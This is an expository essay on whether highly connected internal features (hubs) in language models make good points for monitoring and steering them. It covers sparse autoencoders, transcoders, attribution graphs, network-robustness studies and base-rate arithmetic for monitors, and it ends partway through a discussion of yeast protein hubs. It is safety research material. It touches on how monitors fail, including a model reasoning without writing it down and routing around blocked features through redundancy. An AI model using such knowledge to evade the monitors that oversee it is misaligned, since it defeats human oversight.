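# Whether highly connected internal features are useful chokepoints for monitoring and controlling AI models

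## Features, their connections and what a chokepoint must do

A large language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Anyone with access to the model can inspect all of these numbers, but they aren't labeled. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what they represent. They use tools that split the network's internal activity into components called features and trace how features affect one another. In some of the resulting maps, a few features, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest.

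A monitor (a system that reads a model's activity or text at run time and raises an alarm) cannot easily cover millions of features, so it is appealing to watch a few hubs that connect to much of the network. Hubs also seem like natural places to change what a model does. But a feature that takes part in nearly everything may be of little use for telling what the model is doing right now. Engineers might also do better with sets of features chosen by some criterion other than the number of connections.

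*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text can catch less. Partly for that reason, the company's interpretability team has shifted from decomposing whole networks towards work with more immediate practical uses, including monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

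### Activations, features and the tools that find them

Activations are the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. For each token, the model keeps a running vector of activations called the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes how each layer updates this vector. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting value and everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers can therefore ask how much of a later component's input came from one earlier component.

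A feature is any direction or unit in the network's activity that researchers treat as one component of its computation. It can be a neuron, which is an individual unit of the MLP, but it doesn't have to be. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained tool that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

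x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is that feature's activation on the current input (nearly always zero), b is a constant, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to capture. In the SAEs that they trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the leftover came to between 1 and 15% of the variance.

Whereas an SAE describes a state of the network, a transcoder describes a step in its computation. It takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but through a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by that activation and added to the residual stream.

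Neither tool settles what the right units are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of their features nearly duplicate single neurons. These accounted for roughly half of the active features in late layers. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which makes it harder to name a particular feature as a hub. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes units of another kind: a small collection of internal patterns, each linked to one word, that researchers found with a different mathematical technique.

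### The strength of one connection

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders because of a problem with SAEs. Between an SAE feature before an MLP and another after it lie all of the MLP's neurons, and the strength of the connection through them changes with every input. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the direct contribution has a simple form:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (earlier decoder vector · later encoder vector)

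The dot means a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries (real ones have hundreds or thousands). Feature P has the decoder vector (1, 0, 2), and a later feature R has the encoder vector (0.5, 3, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. On an input where P's activation is 4, P contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6 to R. Another early feature, Q, has the decoder vector (2, −1, 0), so its dot product with R is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. If Q's activation on the same input is 1, it contributes −2. If nothing else feeds R, its total input is 6 − 2 = 4. This kind of transcoder keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, so R's activation is also 4.

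When P is inactive on an input, its contribution falls to zero, but the 1.5 stays the same because it depends only on the trained weights. Such numbers can be informative on their own. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of one GPT-2 feature's encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores belonged to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. The researchers found this without running the model on any text.

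### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph applies the same idea to a whole prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that input, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributes to later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can add to the output of the MLP in that layer and every later one. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a frontier model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

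They then take a single prompt and swap the MLPs for transcoder features. The swap is imperfect, so they add "error nodes" that make up the difference and restore the original output exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the real model produced, which makes direct effects between features linear. An edge is again an activation multiplied by a weight, now summed over all the direct routes from the earlier feature's output to the later feature, including routes through attention to other tokens. The edges coming into a feature add up to its input.

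The full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Finally, they alter features in the real model to see whether the predicted changes follow. In one example, they prompt the model for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, features for "Digital" lead to features that promote a D, "Analytics" and "Group" have similar paths, and all three paths meet at features that promote "DAG". Suppressing the features for a word also weakened the features for its initial.

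Each graph covers one prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, who reviewed replications of the method by several research groups, stress that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A feature with dozens of outgoing edges on one prompt may be inactive on the next. Researchers have to combine graphs from many prompts before they can call a feature a hub of the model, and errors in the individual graphs carry over into the combined result.

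### Which node counts as a hub

The answer depends on the measure. For example, a toy graph of six features might have A and B in an early layer, C and D in the middle, and E and F at the end, with all arrows of equal strength.

Fan-out is the number or total strength of a feature's effects on later features, and fan-in is the same measure for earlier features' effects on it. Degree is the sum of the two. Betweenness measures, across all pairs of nodes, what share of the shortest paths between them runs through a given node. A node's PageRank is the share of time a walker would spend there if it followed arrows at random, but jumped to a random node 15% of the time and at every dead end.

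| Feature | Arrows lead to | Fan-out | Fan-in | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D, F | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | C, F | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| D | E, F | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| E | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| F | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

A has the highest fan-out, F the highest fan-in, C the highest betweenness and E the highest PageRank, while four features tie for the highest degree. C's betweenness is 1.5 because it lies on the only shortest path from B to E and on one of the two shortest paths from A to E.

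Let E stand for a behaviour that someone wants to control. A chokepoint is a feature, or small set of features, that every route to the behaviour must pass through. A is not one, since the route from B through C avoids it. C is not one either, since A also reaches E through D. C and D together block every route (graph theorists call such a set a vertex cut). A feature can therefore be on many routes without being on every route, as C is, and people easily overlook the difference. *Attribution Bias in Philosophical Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which ranks philosophical concepts by betweenness, overstates the role of a high-scoring concept when it says that ideas moving between clusters "must pass through" it.

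Standard measures also fit neural networks imperfectly. Betweenness assumes that information takes the shortest path, as *UniqueRank* (2025) points out, but a model's signals take long and short paths at once. The same paper notes that eigenvector centrality, another common measure, is zero for every node in a directed graph without loops, and attribution graphs have no loops. Ameisen and colleagues use a purpose-built score. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, multiply the values along each path to the output, and add up all the paths. For output E in the toy graph, A scores highest at 0.75, although the behaviour can continue without it. C and D score 0.5 each, and B scores 0.25. The equivalent score between pairs of real features agreed fairly well with the effect of removing the earlier feature (a rank correlation of 0.72).

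### Three things that studies call a connection

Researchers must define an edge before they can count edges, and studies of hubs often use the same terms for different definitions.

Some edges, such as the 1.5 between P and R, come from weights. These edges take little compute and don't depend on any prompt, but they include connections that the model never uses. Two features that are never active together on real text can still have a large weight between them, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. A fan-out figure based on raw weights includes these unused connections. An attribution-graph edge avoids this problem by including the earlier feature's activation, so a feature that is inactive on a prompt has no edges in that prompt's graph.

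Other edges are measured causal effects. The usual method is ablation, setting a unit's activity to zero or to an average value to see what changes. The result can differ from the attribution edge even in a tiny example. P contributes 6 to R, but removing P lowers R's input from 4 to −2. R's activation is zero when its input is negative, so it falls by only 4. Marks and colleagues similarly define a unit's effect on the model's output as the change in the output score when the unit's activity is overwritten. For example, they might give a neuron processing "The teacher" the value it takes on "The teachers", then measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are".

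The largest study of this kind in the hub literature is Kendiukhov (2026), *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, which examines Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 SAE features in one layer and recorded which features changed in three later layers, across 20 cells. He counted each consistent change larger than 0.5 standard deviations as an edge and found about 1.39 million edges, an average of 343 per feature and a maximum of 2,138. These edges include effects that travel through any number of intermediate features, so the counts per feature are not comparable with the number of arrows leaving a node in an attribution graph.

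Connections can also be defined by correlated activity. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, using a method borrowed from brain imaging. They track every unit in a layer's hidden state as the model processes a text, and connect two units according to how closely their activity rises and falls together. Hubs are the units with the highest degree in that graph. An edge doesn't show which unit influences the other, or whether either does, because both may be responding to a common cause. The graph can also miss influential units, because a unit with constant high activity could have large effects on later layers and still correlate with nothing.

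Two studies show how much it matters what counts as a link. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used a biology textbook to build two graphs over the same set of features. One links features that tend to appear in the same passages. The other links features through transcoder pathways active in a chosen sentence, which they say answers a different question. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) combine approaches. They estimate which neurons matter to each of ten million predictions by the model Llama-3.1-8B, then link neurons that matter on the same prompts more often than expected from how often each matters overall. Without that correction, neurons that matter on many prompts would be linked to almost all the others. The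 links are still statistical, so they follow up with ablation.

### Four tests for a useful chokepoint

A high connection count, of whichever kind, does not by itself make a feature useful for safety. Four things do:

1. The behaviour must pass through the feature or set of features.
2. Its activity must distinguish that behaviour from others.
3. Changing it must change the behaviour without wide damage.
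4. The model must not easily work round it.

Monitoring needs the first two. Control needs all four.

Shilov and colleagues give an example of the first test. Their method found six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Ablating all six changed the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. When they instead kept these six and four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. So within those layers the behaviour runs through this small group, which counting edges could not have established. In the toy graph, node A has the highest fan-out, yet E can still be reached without it, so a high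 edge count alone does not show that Kendiukhov's hubs are, as he suggests, bottlenecks through which information must flow.

For monitoring, a weaker form of the first test may be enough. A signal that always accompanies the behaviour is as good as one on the causal path, provided it still accompanies the behaviour in untested cases.

The second test is about false alarms, and it is hard to pass when the behaviour being monitored is rare. If a feature is active on every dangerous request and on 20% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, an alarm on that feature goes off about 2,000 times for each real case. The 20% figure matches a threshold used by Shilov and colleagues, who label a neuron "always on" when it ranks among the most influential in its layer on more than a fifth of prompts. They removed 17 such neurons from their groups. The model may depend on an always-on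 neuron even though the neuron's activity is almost no help in identifying the current task.

Steering means raising, lowering or adding a feature's activity to change what the model does. Steering a feature with many outgoing effects may also change other behavior. In the toy graph, blocking C and D stops E, but blocking D also removes one of F's three inputs. Narrow interventions are possible, however. Marks and colleagues took a classifier that was supposed to predict people's professions but had learned to rely on gender, and ablated the features that a human judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to guessing. They chose those features by their meaning and their causal effect on the output, not by their number of connections.

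The last test concerns redundancy, the ability of other units to supply the effect of one that has been removed. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons does almost nothing, and predictions start to break down only when several are removed together. Blocking only the most connected of the six would therefore change very little. Redundancy is less of a problem for monitoring, because reading a feature removes nothing that other units could compensate for.

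## The case for hubs, from networks that fail when hubs are removed

Many networks fail when they lose a few of their best-connected nodes, or hubs. This suggests that hubs are good places to intervene, and if most of what spreads through a network soon reaches them, they are good places for a monitor too. The supporting studies cover the internet, yeast cells, student friendships and simulated neurons. None of them tests a monitor inside an AI model, so the case for hubs in AI models rests on analogy.

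### Random failure and targeted attack

The best-known result comes from Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They built two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. In the first, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had close to four. They built the second by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, here roughly as 1/k³. Nodes with 20 links are therefore about one-eighth as common as nodes with 10, but a few nodes can still have 100 or more.

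They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of nodes at random left the average path unchanged, while removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In the evenly linked network, it hardly mattered which nodes they removed. The scale-free network broke into fragments once they removed the most connected 18% of its nodes. Under random removal, it shrank as single nodes dropped off and didn't break apart until very late.

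Real networks looked even more fragile. On a map of 6,209 autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the internet, removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length, and the map broke up when about 3% were removed. Removing 2.5% at random had no effect. Albert and colleagues also tested a sample of 325,729 web pages, ranked by their number of outgoing links (fan-out), and it broke up when the top 6.7% were removed.

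One of their illustrations compares two networks of 130 nodes. In the scale-free network, the five most connected nodes and their immediate neighbours covered more than 60% of the nodes. In the evenly linked network, the top five and their neighbours covered only 27%. A few sensors on the hubs of a scale-free network would therefore be on or next to most of its nodes.

### Why hubs hold a network together

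A short calculation explains both the toughness and the fragility. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000) derived it for networks with random links in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, and they credit Molloy and Reed with an earlier derivation of its central condition. The calculation determines when a network has a giant component, a connected cluster containing a sizeable share of all the nodes.

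Let k be a node's number of links, P(k) the share of nodes with k links, ⟨k⟩ the average of k, and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. Pick a link at random and follow it to one end. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to be there as a node with one, because ten times as many links lead to it. The chance of finding a node with k links is therefore kP(k)/⟨k⟩, and the average number of links at the node is

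κ = Σ k × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

One of these links is the one just followed, so κ − 1 links lead onward. The cluster keeps growing if κ − 1 is above 1, because each step then reaches more nodes than the one before, and it soon stops growing if κ − 1 is below 1. A giant component therefore exists as long as κ is greater than 2.

Now suppose that a fraction p of the nodes fails at random. Each onward link still leads to a working node with probability 1 − p, so the average number of useful onward links falls to (κ − 1)(1 − p). The network breaks when this reaches 1:

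(κ − 1)(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

The network breaks after losing 1 − 1/4 = 75% of its nodes when κ = 5, and 1 − 1/49, or about 98%, when κ = 50.

κ is also 5 for the evenly linked network in the experiment above, since κ in such a network is the average number of links plus 1. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, gives the equivalent formula for this case, 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, which is again 0.75. Albert and colleagues reported that this network breaks up at 0.28 under both kinds of removal. That figure looks wrong for random removal, but their results for the scale-free network don't depend on it.

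Removing hubs first is so effective because κ depends on the square of k. In a randomly linked network of 100,000 nodes, where 99,000 have 2 links each and 1,000 hubs have 100 each, the hubs are 1% of the nodes but supply 96% of the sum of the squared link counts. Here ⟨k⟩ is 2.98, ⟨k²⟩ is about 104 and κ is about 35, so random failures would have to destroy 97% of the nodes to break the network. Removing only the 1,000 hubs lowers κ to about 1.7, which also breaks it. An ordinary node reached along a surviving link then has just one other link, and that link still works only two times in three because about a third of all link ends belonged to hubs.

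In scale-free networks with an exponent below 3, κ increases without limit as the network grows. Cohen and colleagues put the internet's exponent at about 2.5 and calculated that random failures would have to remove more than 99% of its nodes to break it apart. *Network robustness and fragility* (2000) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It found that a network with that exponent and a cutoff on hub size can lose over 80% of its nodes at random and stay connected, but is fragile when the most connected nodes are removed first. In a follow-up, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), Cohen and colleagues applied the κ condition to the removal of hubs and noted that the disruption becomes significant well before the network breaks apart.

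### Evidence from cells and epidemics

Yeast cells are more likely to die when they lose a highly connected protein. In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001) compared a map of 2,240 physical interactions among 1,870 yeast proteins with records of what happens to the cell when the gene for one protein is deleted. Deletion was lethal for about 21% of proteins with five or fewer links and about 62% of those with more than 15. *Gene networks from DNA microarray data* (2002) found the same tendency in a network of 5,293 yeast genes. All six of the most connected genes were essential, compared with 18.2% of genes overall.

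These are real effects on a living cell, so they are better evidence than path lengths. But the highly connected group made up only 0.7% of the 1,572 proteins with known deletion results, or about 11 proteins, of which about seven were essential. By the same arithmetic, about 300 proteins with five or fewer links were essential too. Guarding only the hubs would have protected the cell against very few of the deletions that kill it. Biologists have also proposed other explanations for why hubs are more often essential.

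Vaccination gives the clearest example of control through hubs. Immunising people at random can require coverage of 80 to 100% to stop a disease, and 95% for measles. Immunising the most connected people first takes far fewer doses but requires knowing who they are. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes avoiding this requirement by choosing people at random, asking each to name a random contact, and immunising the contact. This works because well-connected people are at the end of more links, which is also the reasoning behind κ. In the imaginary network above, a randomly chosen node is a hub 1% of the time, while a node reached along a random link is a hub 34% of the time.

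In scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, they calculated that the method cuts the required coverage from nearly 100% to about 25%. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) likewise gives a figure of 20 to 25%, which is still more than full targeting needs. In a model with millions of features, researchers could find hubs without mapping everything by sampling features and following a single strong edge from each.

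The closest precedent for monitoring is a study of influenza at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, followed 319 randomly chosen students and 425 students whom the first group had named as friends. The epidemic in the friend group ran 14.7 days ahead of the random group when measured by medical staff's diagnoses, and 3.2 days ahead when measured by self-reported symptoms. If the researchers had analysed the diagnoses as they came in, they would have seen a significant lead on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak.

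A student's expected diagnosis came 5.6 days earlier for each additional person who named them as a friend. The number of friends a student named made no such difference, but this was a weak test because the survey allowed only three names and most students gave three. Students who rated themselves as more popular were not diagnosed significantly earlier. If the result carries over to AI models at all, it favours features with high fan-in over features with high fan-out.

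The study also depended on a precise measurement. Christakis and Fowler checked every student for influenza, so a central student with a broken leg would not have counted as a case. When a hub feature becomes active in a model, an engineer sees only a number rise, which may happen for many different reasons. Christakis and Fowler used connectivity to choose whom to examine and diagnosis to establish who had influenza. A hub-based monitor would also need a way to identify why the hub became active.

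### Separating hubs from the amount removed

Removing a hub also removes its many connections. If removing 50 hubs does more harm than removing 50 random nodes, the hubs may have been in especially important positions, or the researchers may simply have deleted more connections. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (Jagdev, Bertram and Yu, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these two explanations.

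The researchers simulated 1,000 neurons that communicate through brief pulses in a scale-free network. They removed the hubs, which were the top 7.5% of excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire) by total connections. In one control, they removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random. In a second, they kept all the neurons but deleted random connections, as many as were lost when the hubs were removed. They measured how strongly the network responded to a short stimulus, and how synchronously the neurons fired when driven by noise alone.

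| Removed | Peak response to the stimulus (Hz) | Peak coherence of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50 | 20 |
| Random neurons, as many as the hubs | slightly below 50 | 17 |
| Random connections, as many as the hubs had | 38 | 13 |
| Hubs | 10 | 11 |

The two measures lead to different conclusions. Removing the hubs lowered the stimulus response by 40 Hz, while removing the same number of connections at random lowered it by only 12 Hz, so the arrangement of connections around hubs matters for passing on a signal. Coherence fell by 9 points when the hubs were removed and by 7 when the random connections were, so most of that damage comes from the number of connections lost. With only the first control, an experimenter would have compared 11 with 17 and overestimated the hubs' importance.

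Jagdev and colleagues conclude that hubs contribute something that neither control reproduces, but they don't claim that hubs explain the whole advantage of the scale-free layout. Researchers who remove hubs from language models need the same two controls.

### The objection from the internet's real layout

The internet was the main example in the attack-tolerance results, and internet engineers objected. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) presents four small networks. Each node has the same number of links in all four, but the links connect different pairs of nodes. In one network, the hubs are in the middle and link to each other. Another is a simplified version of Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network. Its core is a sparse mesh of fast routers with few links each, and its hubs are at the edge, where they gather traffic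 from many users with slow connections.

Abilene has this structure for practical reasons. A router can handle only so much total traffic, so a router with many links must run each of them slowly, and long cables are expensive. Doyle and colleagues calculated how much traffic each toy network could carry under these limits. The Abilene version could carry 5.76 × 10¹¹ bits per second. The hub-centred one could carry only 4.89 × 10⁹, less than a hundredth as much, because its central hubs became saturated.

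They also deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage. In the hub-centred network, these were the hubs. In the Abilene version, they were core routers with few links, and removing a hub cut off only the low-bandwidth users attached to it. Even after heavy damage, the Abilene version carried more traffic than the intact hub-centred network. So two networks can have the same list of degrees but very different weak points. The κ calculation doesn't capture this because it is based on random linking, which almost never produces a layout like Abilene's.

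This doesn't directly refute the 3% figure, because Albert and colleagues used a map of autonomous systems, while Doyle and colleagues describe individual routers. But *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (2005) extends the objection to maps of autonomous systems, on the ground that they leave out how internet routing detects a break and sends traffic another way. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* (2019) took three such maps, generated altered versions that kept only some of their structural properties, and simulated attacks on them. It concludes that the distribution of links isn't enough to establish how robust a network is.

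A defender of hubs can accept all this and choose hubs by position as well as by degree. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, lists targeting by betweenness among the most effective immunisation strategies. But calculating betweenness requires a map of the whole network, so the easier method of asking for contacts is no longer enough. The objection is also especially strong for AI, because training adjusts a model's weights to make it perform well, which gives little reason to expect random links between its features. As in Abilene, the components that matter most could have few connections.

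### The objection that scale-free networks are rare

Researchers also dispute how many real networks are scale-free. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest standard, and 49% showed no evidence of a power law. In 88% of cases, a log-normal distribution, which can also produce some very large values, fitted at least as well as a power law.

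The replies are partly about definitions. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, argue that nobody should expect a perfect power law in messy data. They require only that the pattern hold approximately among the largest degrees, and so count 49% of the undirected networks in their own collection as scale-free. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares each network with smaller samples of itself and finds that many pass as scale-free once the analysis allows for their limited size. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes a field split between those who study idealised infinite networks and those who study finite data. He agrees that it matters far more whether a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are not vanishingly rare, than whether it follows a power law.

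Holme's point settles most of the argument about hubs. The derivation above doesn't assume a power law. It needs κ, which anyone can compute from a list of degrees, and the imaginary network with two kinds of node is as vulnerable as any scale-free one. Broido and Clauset agree that scale-free models can be useful for some calculations, such as finding the threshold at which an epidemic spreads, even when the real distribution is merely heavy-tailed.

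Part of their criticism still holds. In an ideal scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ should grow rapidly relative to ⟨k⟩² as the network gets larger, but they found little sign of this in their data. Extreme results, such as a network that survives the random loss of 99% of its nodes, may therefore apply to fewer real networks than the theory suggests. Claims about a language model's attack tolerance should rest on κ calculated from the model's measured graph, not on the κ of the internet.

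### What must hold for a model's features

The analogy works only if loss of connectivity is a good proxy for loss of function. In their review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002), Albert and Barabási acknowledge that robustness almost always has a dynamical component, but they consider only the topological one. That simplification is reasonable for a network meant to connect things, but a language model has to produce the right next token, and the "an" experiment showed that it can still do so after losing nearly all the MLP neurons in several layers.

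A network can also fail while its parts stay connected. The simulated neurons of Jagdev and colleagues had about 20 outgoing connections each on average, so the network almost certainly stayed connected without its hubs, yet its response fell by four-fifths. Doyle and colleagues note that the internet handles the loss of parts well but handles parts that keep running and misbehave badly, as when a worm takes over a computer. Harmful behaviour by an AI model is usually of the second kind, since every component may be working normally.

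Kendiukhov's map of a cell model is also much denser than the networks that broke up under attack. Its features average 343 links each, compared with about four per node in those networks. Even if every feature in the top tenth had the maximum of 2,138 links, removing them all would leave the others with more than 140 each on average. A graph that dense doesn't fragment when it loses its hubs, so if ablating them does harm the model, the reason must be what those features compute.

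The edges must also be real. The edges between features depend on the method researchers choose, unlike cables or friendships, which exist whether or not anyone studies them. Some edges may be links the model doesn't use. These errors matter most at hubs because κ depends on squared degrees. If the model doesn't use half of a hub's 100 edges, the hub's contribution to ⟨k²⟩ is four times too large, and the graph exaggerates how much the model depends on that hub.

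## The case against hubs as generic and uninformative

A hub may be a poor place for a monitor even if its edges are all real and ablating it badly damages the model. A feature that contributes to nearly every computation is active during harmful and harmless ones alike, so knowing that it is active doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, cutting the main cable into a house stops every appliance, but detecting current in the cable doesn't show which appliance is on.

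A feature can have many connections even if it is rarely active. The second most connected feature in Kendiukhov's cell model, for example, is labeled as one particular step of cell division. This argument assumes that hubs are active most of the time, so it applies only to those that are.

### A monitoring example

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 inputs, 100 are harmful. One monitor tracks a hub that is active on 96% of the harmful inputs and 95% of the harmless ones. Another tracks a specific feature that is active on 60% of the harmful inputs and 1% of the harmless ones.

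| | Hub | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs on which it is active | 96 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless inputs on which it is active | 94,905 of 99,900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.01 | 60 |
| Probability of harm when it is active | 0.10% | 5.7% |
| Probability of harm when it is inactive | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Mutual information with harm | 0.0000016 bits | 0.0030 bits |

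The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful inputs on which the feature is active, divided by the share of harmless inputs on which it is active. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the feature active are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Here the prior odds are 1 to 999. Seeing the hub active barely changes them, while seeing the specific feature active raises them to 60 to 999, a probability of about 5.7%.

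The hub catches 96 of the harmful inputs and the specific feature catches 60, but the share caught isn't enough to choose between them, because the hub would also flag 95% of all traffic. The specific feature isn't good enough to block requests by itself either, since it raises about 17 false alarms for each real one. It could, however, select the 1% of traffic that deserves a slower, more resource-intensive check. Adding a second feature with the same rates and unrelated errors would raise the probability of harm to 78% when both are active. About 390 independent hubs would all have to be active to match the evidence from one specific feature.

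Mutual information puts the active and inactive cases into a single number. For a feature's state f (active or not) and a label h (harmful or not), it is

I = Σ p(f, h) × log₂ [ p(f, h) / (p(f) p(h)) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations. It is zero if the feature and the label are independent, and otherwise equals the average reduction in uncertainty about h from learning f. The uncertainty in this example is only 0.0114 bits to begin with, because nearly every input is harmless. The specific feature removes 26% of it and the hub removes about 0.014%.

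### The comparison with text search

Search engines have long had to deal with the same problem. Almost every document contains "the", so the word is useless for finding the right one. The usual remedy is to weight each word by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is low for common words. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, applied this to SAE features. They trained SAEs on the vectors that a search model produces for passages of text, and weighted each feature by

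IDF = log [ N / (1 + n) ]

where N is the number of passages and n is the number on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, the hub in the example above would get a weight of 0.05 and the specific feature 4.5.

Park and colleagues introduced the weighting because they found that the most frequently active features tended to be abstract and harder to interpret. People given descriptions of a passage's features, with IDF-weighted strengths, picked the right passage out of ten 94% of the time. The researchers didn't report accuracy without the weighting, so the figure doesn't show how much it helped.

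IDF gives rare features high weights, whether or not they have anything to do with harm. A feature active on 1% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones would get a high weight, although its mutual information with harm is zero. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), a paper on training SAEs, describes features that respond to many unrelated patterns as uninformative, along with features so narrow that each matches a single training example.

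Winnicki and colleagues use a filter closer to a likelihood ratio. They found that many highly active features tracked punctuation, formatting or general habits of exposition, so before building their graphs of biology concepts, they compared each feature's activity on a biology textbook with its activity on history and geology textbooks. They favoured features that were more characteristic of biology or concentrated in particular chapters, then checked the candidates against example sentences. They say that if they had built the graph first and looked for hubs afterwards, it would have reflected generic model behaviour as much as biology.

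### Why protein hubs tend to be essential

The case for hubs also relies on the finding that yeast cells are more likely to die when they lose a highly connected protein. Many biologists thought this was because hubs hold the network together. *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?* (He and Zhang, 2006) proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a few interactions between proteins are essential to life and are scattered at random across the network. A protein with many interactions is then more likely to have an essential one, just as someone with many raffle tickets is more likely to hold a winner.

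They estimated the number of winning tickets from a network of 4,126 yeast proteins and 7,356 interactions. In 807 of the interactions, both proteins were essential. He and Zhang then rewired the network at random 10,000 times, keeping each protein's number of links the same, and found an average of only 593 such pairs. They attributed the excess of 214, or about 3% of all interactions, to essential interactions. If α is the chance that an interaction is essential, and β is the chance that a protein is essential for some unrelated reason, then a protein with k interactions is essential with probability

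P = 1 − (1 − β)(1 − α)ᵏ

With estimates of 2.9% for α and 12.6% for β, the formula gives a protein with one interaction a 15% chance of being essential and a protein with ten a 35% chance, and it fitted the data well over that range. Among yeast proteins with no recorded interactions, 11.9% were essential, close to the estimate of β. Essential proteins also had no higher betweenness than other proteins with the same number of links. By this account, essential interactions explain about 43% of essential proteins, and a hub's position in the network adds no further explanation.

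Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, rejected both explanations. They first tested the idea that essential hubs hold the network together. In six yeast networks, removing all the essential proteins caused no more fragmentation than removing the same number of non-essential proteins with similar numbers of links. The raffle model, which they tested on four of these networks, didn't fit either. It implies that two proteins that don't interact should be essential independently of each other, even if they share partners. In one network, 1,849 pairs of non-interacting proteins had at least three partners in common. The model predicted that about 945 of these pairs would match (both essential or both non-essential), but 1,135 did.

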